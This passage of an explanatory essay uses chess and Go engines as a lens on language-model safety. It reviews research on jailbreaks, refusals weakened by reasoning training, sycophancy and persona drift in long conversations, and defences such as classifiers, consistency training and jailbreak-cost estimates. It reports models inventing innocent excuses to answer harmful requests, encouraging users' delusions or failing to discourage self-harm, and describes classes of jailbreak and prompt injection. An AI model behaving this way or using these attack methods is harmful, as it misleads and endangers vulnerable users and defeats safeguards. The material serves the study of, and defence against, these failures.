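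This suggests that susceptibility is partly a general trait of a model. Chang and colleagues' results support this too. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked on their models, but had little effect on which prompts worked. So a developer may be able to predict a new model's failure rate from similar models, but may still have to test it to find out which jailbreaks work.

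### Refusals weakened by harmless training

Safety training can also lose its effect on requests that it did cover. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, code or similar problems to write out their reasoning before answering. They gave both these and the original models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models 60 to 95% of the time. The researchers counted even fairly mild answers as harmful, but used the same standard for both groups.

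The reasoning models could still recognise harm. When the researchers asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95 to 99% as unsafe. But in their reasoning they often made up an innocent explanation for the request, for example that someone asking how to steal credit card details was testing a shop's security. These explanations appeared in 20 to 60% of the successful cases, so they account for only part of the loss.

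To check whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach took 102 cases from one model and had that model rewrite each excuse until it was no longer an excuse. They measured the model's internal activity along two directions, one associated with complying and the other with judging a request harmful. The original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed each score by at most 0.2.

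This problem appeared in several model families, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and after different kinds of reasoning training, so it is unlikely to be an accident of single training runs. As few as 1,000 reasoning examples could cause it. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training brought its refusal rate back above 95%. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses, but the model refused anyway.

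Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites earlier work that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines the loss of safety using 10,000 reasoning examples. Over half of them are mathematics and none are harmful, so a developer who screens training data only for dangerous material would find nothing wrong with them.

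### Jailbreaks in familiar language

After reasoning training, Yong and Bach's models complied with harmful requests that the original models had refused. The requests were neither disguised nor unusual, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the change. The models could still identify the harm, but the training seems to have changed how they responded to it.

Research on models' internal activity makes this plausible. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the representation of harmfulness remains. Training such a model on more kinds of harmful request may not help much if it already represents them as harmful.

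Jailbreaks by users can be equally plain. The excuses that Yong and Bach found resemble a known class of jailbreak in which the user claims an innocent purpose in everyday language. In a jailbreak spread over a long conversation, each message may look ordinary. Almost every conversation combines ordinary parts in a way that safety training never included, just as almost every chess game soon reaches a new position, and models handle most conversations safely. Calling these jailbreaks off-distribution because their exact combination is new therefore does not explain why they work.

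Researchers can use unfamiliarity to predict which jailbreaks will work only if they measure it before they know the results. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) proposes one way to measure it. In its theory, training protects a model against a jailbreak to the extent that the jailbreak's surface changes overlap with those seen in training. Its experiments trained models on trick questions designed to catch careless reasoning. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings, especially when ordinary safety training followed, but also made them refuse harmless requests more often.

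## Ordinary users and gradual drift in long conversations

A user can lead a model away from its safety training without trying to jailbreak it. Conversational drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a long exchange, whether or not the user intends it. It can happen because a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again before each reply. If u stands for the user's messages and r for the model's replies, the input at turn t is

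u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ

The model's own replies therefore influence its later ones. If it is slightly too flattering at turn 5, more flattery becomes a natural continuation at turn 6, and the user's next message responds to the flattery too. After 200 turns the conversation may be unlike anything in the safety training, although no single message was unusual. In chess, a series of quiet, ordinary pawn moves leads to an unusual locked position in much the same way.

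A chess engine has the advantage of choosing each move from the current position, and apart from a few rules, such as the fifty-move rule, it doesn't matter how the game got there. A language model has to work out the current state from a transcript that includes its own mistakes. If a model misunderstood something in 3% of turns and never recovered, it would have a 0.97²⁰, or 54%, chance of still being on track after 20 turns, but only about 5% after 100. If it always recovered by the next turn, it would be right 97% of the time however long the conversation lasted. These numbers are invented, but models do have difficulty recovering.

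### Losing track of a task

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving school mathematics problems. In each run, the model received the task either all at once or piece by piece from a simulated user. For example, the user asked how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight and only later mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

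Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the task one piece at a time. When they received the same pieces together in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the task into pieces caused little of the drop.

The researchers ran each task ten times. A model's best results, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details early and then rely on their own wrong answers. The problem appeared even in two-turn conversations, so length alone cannot explain it. The two reasoning models did no better than the others, and their longer replies contained more assumptions.

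Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants without losing any ability. The small drop in the models' best results fits this explanation.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests the effect of the model's own replies more directly. Models attempted 48 mathematics problems with either the full conversation or only the user's messages as input. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its earlier replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%, while a smaller drop for Llama-4 Scout could have been chance. Removing the replies also shortens the input, so their content may not account for the whole difference.

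Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which models kept track of things such as budgets and warehouse stock. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, but accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When the models received a correct summary of the current state with each new message, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary gave the model the current state, just as the board gives an engine the current position. However, most conversations don't have a program like the one that produced these summaries, which always had the right answer.

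The decline was hard to detect from the replies, which remained much more coherent and consistent than they were accurate. Repeated answers to the same question also became more alike. KataGo's confidence was similarly misleading when it was about to lose a ring of stones.

Şenol tested small or older models, so newer ones may decline more slowly, but they still decline on some tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain part of that fall.

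### Conversations that harmed users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Length may not have caused them, because a chatbot's declaration of love may lead a user to keep talking. The participants were also in the study because they had been harmed, so the figures cannot show how common such conversations are.

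Many of the same researchers then built a test from these logs, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users to newer models, which wrote a new reply to each user message. Another model judged the replies, using a method that had agreed with human judgements 78% of the time. Each test continued from the original transcript, so the new replies never affected the later conversation.

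To measure the effect of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Longer histories also contain more bad replies to imitate, so to estimate the effect of length itself, the researchers adjusted for how often earlier chatbot messages had shown each behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of replies claiming a personal bond by about six. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users do harm.

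The table shows how often replies contained each kind of behaviour in the main test, which used excerpts of up to 20 messages.

| Behaviour | Original conversations | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

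The original figures are a poor baseline because the researchers chose excerpts that contained these behaviours. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better the second time. Comparing the two replayed models is fairer and shows a large improvement by OpenAI. Other developers made uneven progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies, and claims of a personal bond were more common in Claude Opus 4.7 than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

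The replayed histories may also put a model in a conversation it would never have reached by itself. The Penrose chess positions have the same limitation, since engines rarely reach such fortresses in their own games.

### A persona that changes

A model's persona is the character it presents, normally that of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, looked for this persona inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They subtracted the average activity across these roles from the average when the model behaved normally. This gave them a direction, the assistant axis, along which they could measure how close any reply was to the usual persona.

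Other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three tested models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

In one example, Qwen 3 32B was cautious when a user first suggested that it was conscious. The user kept pressing and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen was telling the user, "You're touching the edges of something real."

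The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Some of the drift may therefore build up in the user's messages, which respond to what the model has said, rather than only inside the model. Unlike pawns on a locked board, which can never move back, a model also moved back towards its usual persona when users made practical requests.

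The further a reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more likely the model was to answer the next question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But a changed persona is not always harmful. A model playing an angel gave fewer harmful answers than one playing a demon, though both were about as far from the usual persona.

### Growing agreement with the user

A model can also become too ready to agree, even if it keeps its persona and remembers everything correctly. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Giving models this history tended to make them more agreeable. The largest increases came from stored profiles of the user, which raised measured agreeableness by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot with a memory may therefore carry some of this effect into a new conversation.

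A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user even if everything it says is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user and finds that a chatbot can draw that user into a false belief by presenting only facts that support that belief. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made such false beliefs less common but did not eliminate them.

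As a simplified example of selection, suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that they have made a great discovery. The chatbot mentions ten true facts, each twice as likely if the discovery is real, and leaves out ten equally strong facts against it. If the user treats the ten facts as a fair sample, the odds become 1,024 to 9, or over 99%. All twenty facts together would have left the chance at 10%.

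Most sycophancy tests are too short to follow such a process. *SPINE* (2026) extends them to up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply. But conversations in the harmed users' logs could run to hundreds of messages.

### Where the chess comparison helps and where it fails

As in chess, the harm may appear long after its cause. A reply that encourages a lonely user to confide in the chatbot may seem kind at turn 10 but contribute to the user's isolation by turn 200. A test that scores single replies would miss this, just as a shallow search misses the trapped bishop. Longer tests help, but Berliner's objection to deeper search applies to them too, because some harm will take longer to appear than the test lasts.

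The comparison doesn't hold for the user's role, because Levy and Kasparov led engines into trouble on purpose and gained from it. A user whose conversation drifts has no such plan and may be the one harmed. Kasparov could see that Fritz had gone wrong, but a user who has come to believe the chatbot's false claim would find it hard to notice the problem.

Ordinary users, unlike the Go attackers, do not search for the conversations in which a model behaves worst. A repair that covers common kinds of drift should therefore last longer than one aimed at attackers.

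### OpenAI's statement and the state lawsuits

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many more messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards.

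On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, among other harms, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

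OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though no system could be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous.

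These are allegations, and the cases may never establish how much long conversations contributed to the harm. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the outcome may depend largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the company will argue that the people harmed were in crisis before they used ChatGPT.

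### Remedies and their measured effects

When a model loses track of a task, the simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user revealed tasks gradually and 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end. It scored 93.0 when it received the whole task at the start, so a user who can restate everything may do better to do so in a new conversation.

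Training can close most of this gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained a copy of each model that received a task over several turns to match the behaviour of another copy that saw the complete task in a single message. This method resembles starting AlphaZero's training games from fortresses. The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. But they had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and completing a task over several turns differs from staying safe over hundreds.

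For persona drift, Lu and colleagues tried limiting how far a model's internal activity could move from the assistant end of the axis. Their method, activation capping, changes the activity h to

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the method moves it up to 5. A position of 7 stays as it is.

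Capping reduced harmful answers to deliberate persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four general tests. The evidence that it helps with gradual drift is a handful of replayed conversations, in which the capped models stopped encouraging delusions or isolation. The replays kept the user's messages the same, although a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

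OpenAI has changed its deployed models several times, and announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The replayed conversations provide little evidence that this helps. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Qwen's reasoning often excused harmful replies as fiction or role play, and Yong and Bach found similar excuses.

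OpenAI's own tests of an updated GPT-5 were more encouraging. The Decoder reported that compliance with the company's rules on psychosis-related prompts rose from 27% to 92%, and OpenAI put reliability in longer, difficult conversations at over 95%. If a model had a 95% chance of responding properly to each risky message, independently of the others, it would handle twenty of them without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced another update, designed to recognise signs of risk that emerge gradually.

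## 2024 to 2026: what defences have achieved against jailbreaks

A defence against jailbreaks can succeed to different degrees. It may stop one jailbreak but not a reworded version of it. It may stop a whole class of jailbreaks, including versions nobody has tried yet. Or it may make working jailbreaks take more time and money to find without stopping them.

Developers often report how many of a fixed set of jailbreaks still succeed, but this number does not distinguish between these outcomes. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 working jailbreaks and trains a model until only ten of them work. The success rate has fallen from 100% to 1%, but if an attacker can find a new jailbreak in an hour, the model is hardly any safer. The time and effort an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak is a better measure.

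That effort matters most for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on most harmful requests of a given kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that building a chemical or biological weapon takes answers to many questions, and that a non-expert cannot check whether the answers are right. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to such a person.

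### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training, the usual way to harden a model, looks for the model f with the smallest value of

average over requests x of (max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y))

where T is a collection of disguises, t(x) is the request in disguise t, y is the right response and L measures the model's error. Training finds the disguise that fools the model worst on each request and corrects the model there.

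T can contain only disguises the developers know about. The OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against current jailbreaks and attackers find new ones.

Many published defences looked much stronger in their original evaluations than they did against attacks designed specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, adapting an attack to each. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods, and held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against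 most of them.

One defence added to every conversation a protective instruction that its developers had tuned on earlier jailbreaks. Two attacks adapted to this defence succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. Two other defences dealt with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Standard attacks on these succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones over 95%. The same types of attack worked with these defences as without them, so the defences had blocked only particular wordings. None of the 12 defences proved robust, including the three that trained the model itself on examples of attacks.

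Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much time and money that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure. This is a sensible standard for protecting secrets from a wealthy opponent. But a defence can fail it and still stop someone with an evening and fifty dollars to spend, so the study provides little evidence about whether attacks are taking more time and money.

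### The same answer however the user asks

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to a request however the user frames it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected between 830 and 1,330 harmful requests for each model that it refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were written as jailbreaks. They had the model write a new refusal to each plain request, then trained it to give the same refusal to the jailbreak version. Developers don't have to write the refusals themselves, and the model can generate new ones if their policy changes.

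On one test, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became noticeably worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful. A second version of the method trained the model so that its internal activity, instead of its words, matched on the text shared by the plain request and the jailbreak. The table gives averages over two tests of each kind.

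| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the words | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching the internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The two tests of harmless requests had only 191 requests between them, all chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals than the table suggests. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless examples to the training would solve much of the problem. A more serious limit is that the jailbreaks were a fixed set. Some were of kinds the model had trained on, and no attacker adapted to the trained model.

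*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes the method and adds an adaptive test. Copying refusals written in advance can teach a model the look of the training examples instead of the general rule. In the new version, the model writes its own response to the jailbreak at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that response word by word. The score for each word (strictly, each piece of a word) is

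δ = ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the model in training gave the word and q is the probability from the frozen copy. Training lowers the average of δ. Suppose the model in training begins a harmful answer with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.8, while the frozen copy gives it 0.001. Then δ is ln 800, or about 6.7, and training makes that word less likely. If the model instead begins a refusal, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.999, δ is about −1.6 and the refusal becomes more likely. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes, which change as it improves.

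The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Without this training, the models failed on 32 to 38% of the requests when attacked with fixed jailbreaks. The older method brought this down to between 0 and 4%, and the new one to 0 or 1%, so the two methods were hard to tell apart on this test.

The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each finished defence, much as the Go researchers retrained their adversary. It succeeded on about 97% of requests to the undefended models. With the older method in place, it succeeded on about 12% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 4% to Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the new method. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two defences did about equally well. According to the paper's abstract, the older method stopped only 87% of attacks on average, which doesn't match these figures, but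 the new method did better overall by either account.

The older method did well on gpt-oss-20b, but it reduced the model's accuracy to below 10% on all three tests of general ability. The new method preserved much more of that accuracy. A model that can barely do anything is also hard to jailbreak, so a defence's success rate means little without such tests.

This is the best evidence that consistency training can stop a class of jailbreaks, since the attacker could search for new wordings and still mostly failed. But the attacker had a limited number of training steps, and even zero successes in 100 requests would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. KataGo also stopped every attack it had trained on, but researchers then found new ones by using more computing power.

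### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate program, called a classifier, to detect harmful content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to do this, mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but forbids one for mustard gas. Another language model turns the list into a large set of sample conversations, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train one classifier to judge prompts and a second to score the response as the main model writes it. The second classifier can stop a response partway. To cover a new danger, the developers extend the list and retrain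 the classifiers, without changing the main model.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a guarded prototype. Participants had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with similar detail to the unguarded model's.

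The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more practical version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement, reports that 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers blocked about 95% of the jailbreaks that got past the model's own safety training. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for real users by 0.38 percentage points, a rise small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

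In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

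Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The classifiers also stayed the same all week, as KataGo had in the Go experiments. Outside a contest, Anthropic could have noticed people who kept triggering the classifiers and trained against any jailbreaks they found.

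### Lower costs for the defender

Safeguards require extra computing and cause needless refusals, and these drawbacks determine whether a company will use a safeguard at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both.

They first replaced the separate judgements of prompt and response with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. Some responses look harmless alone but are clearly harmful in context, so this change addresses a class of jailbreaks instead of individual ones. It also made the classifiers use 50% more computation.

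The next version screened every conversation with a small classifier and sent only about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so more false alarms are acceptable.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a formula applied to the internal activity that the main model produces anyway. In simplified form, the probe's score is

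z = w·h + b

where h is that activity, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. The probe passed 5.5% of conversations on to a larger classifier, and the system then combined their scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so a jailbreak that fools one may not fool the other.

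The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute use is relative to the first design.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
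| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute required has clearly fallen. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement cannot come from the new architecture.

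The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final design were no better than the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The drop from 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand attempts could therefore easily be luck. Taken together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is stronger evidence of progress. However, the guarded models changed between tests, as did some of the questions and rewards.

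The time attackers needed follows a similar pattern. Four of the jailbreaks against the first design got all eight answers with half of an unguarded model's detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found such a jailbreak for the two later designs, though outside experts broke the two-stage system with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

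Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks against the older classifier design affected Claude Opus 4 on a test of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A would-be weapon maker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive instructions that don't work. The difference between the two results also suggests that a better jailbreak could reduce accuracy less.

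Many academic detectors have never faced such determined attackers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used exact knowledge of how several detectors worked to attack them. These detectors look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. One detector's catch rate fell to nearly zero, and 78 to 90% of attacks both fooled it and produced a harmful answer.

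Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that tracks how a prompt's closest neighbours change from layer to layer of the model. On one older, small model, it caught 85% of jailbreaks designed to evade it. But it also flagged 5% of harmless prompts in their tests. That would be 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, while Anthropic's final system refuses about 500 in a million. With that many false alarms, the detector could at most serve as a first screen.

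### More reasoning before an answer

A developer can also let a reasoning model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this protects two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. A model might have to solve an arithmetic problem despite a passage an attacker had written to make it answer 42, or look up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. More reasoning usually made the attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. In some cases the success rate rose at first, perhaps because a model needs a little reasoning to do what the attacker wants at all. The improvement held across quite different attacks, so more reasoning seems to protect against classes of attack rather than single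 wordings.

More reasoning did not reliably stop requests for harmful information, however. Attackers who could keep rephrasing a request often found a version that the rules did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it cannot settle what an unclear one means, and jailbreaks often target unclear rules.

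The benefit of reasoning also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack are closer to the model's training data. Its experiments support this and imply that reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, so developers can't rely on it to make up for narrow safety training. Similarly, in chess, extra search helped Stockfish 15 with fortresses much more than it helped Stockfish 8, which had a cruder evaluation.

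*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but that longer reasoning made the models consistently easier to attack when attackers could see it. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so this defence suits companies that keep the reasoning on their own computers.

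### What it costs to break different models

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go attacks, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with him, describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse. In July 2026 FAR.AI published prices for breaking four leading models, after attacking them with the same tools under the same conditions.

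According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyberattacks. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. For Grok, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

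The $14,000 is a minimum because the testers never found a jailbreak. If each attempt costs c dollars and has a probability p of producing a universal jailbreak, the average cost of finding one is c/p. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30,000 attempts at $1 each all fail. Then p is very probably below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which puts the average cost above $10,000. Another 30,000 failures would raise that minimum to $20,000.

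But the estimate applies only to this way of searching. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI had also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, so Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI knew how to look for.

Even with these reservations, the more than two hundredfold difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to attribute to the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The cheap jailbreaks therefore reflect what some companies have left undone more than what is technically possible.

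The strong models' safeguards protect the public less than the cost of jailbreaking them suggests, because an attacker can choose among models. If all four models gave equally useful answers, an attacker would have to pay only $58, the lowest of the four costs. Making Claude or GPT more expensive to jailbreak would not change that.

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had found even weaker defences in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every field. Pelrine is the researcher who beat KataGo by hand. The jailbreaks took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, and none required special expertise. They barely reduced the model's capability in biology, chemistry and programming.

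The 15-minute jailbreak succeeded every time. Someone had already published it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without any change. DeepSeek's safeguards had not improved against this known attack.

Anthropic can retrain its classifiers when someone reports a jailbreak, and the new version then applies to every Claude user. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. As Struppek and colleagues note, it can fix the next model but not the copies people already have, so a published jailbreak will keep working on those copies.

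## Which lessons of chess and Go carry over to language models

Chess and Go suggest five predictions about language models. The table marks how well the evidence so far supports each one.

| Prediction | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| A patch stops the known attack before it stops the whole class | Supported |
| Strength on average does not ensure strength in the worst case | Supported |
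| More computation helps with short sight, but less with a wrong rule | Mixed |
| Training on the situations that users will create helps most | Mixed |
| Attacks become more expensive before they disappear | Supported |

### Patches and the attacks that follow them

Training KataGo on rings of stones stopped the original attack, but a slightly different ring soon worked. Defences for language models have usually failed against modified attacks too, including most of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested.

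Some defences have also stopped attacks their developers did not anticipate. Consistency training mostly held against an attacker that could search for new wordings. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also found that defences often transferred better to a new kind of attack in larger models than in smaller ones. KataGo's trouble with new rings may therefore be a poor guide to much larger networks.

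Long before anyone attacked KataGo, people disagreed about whether training against attacks could ever remove every weakness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on systems that classify images, describes a 2018 exchange between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful search would always find inputs that break a trained network, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that such training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

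The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view. In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers to resist small changes to a picture. The changes that still fooled these classifiers also misled people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, so people at least partly shared the remaining errors. The ring attacks are evidence against his view, because any amateur can answer them.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

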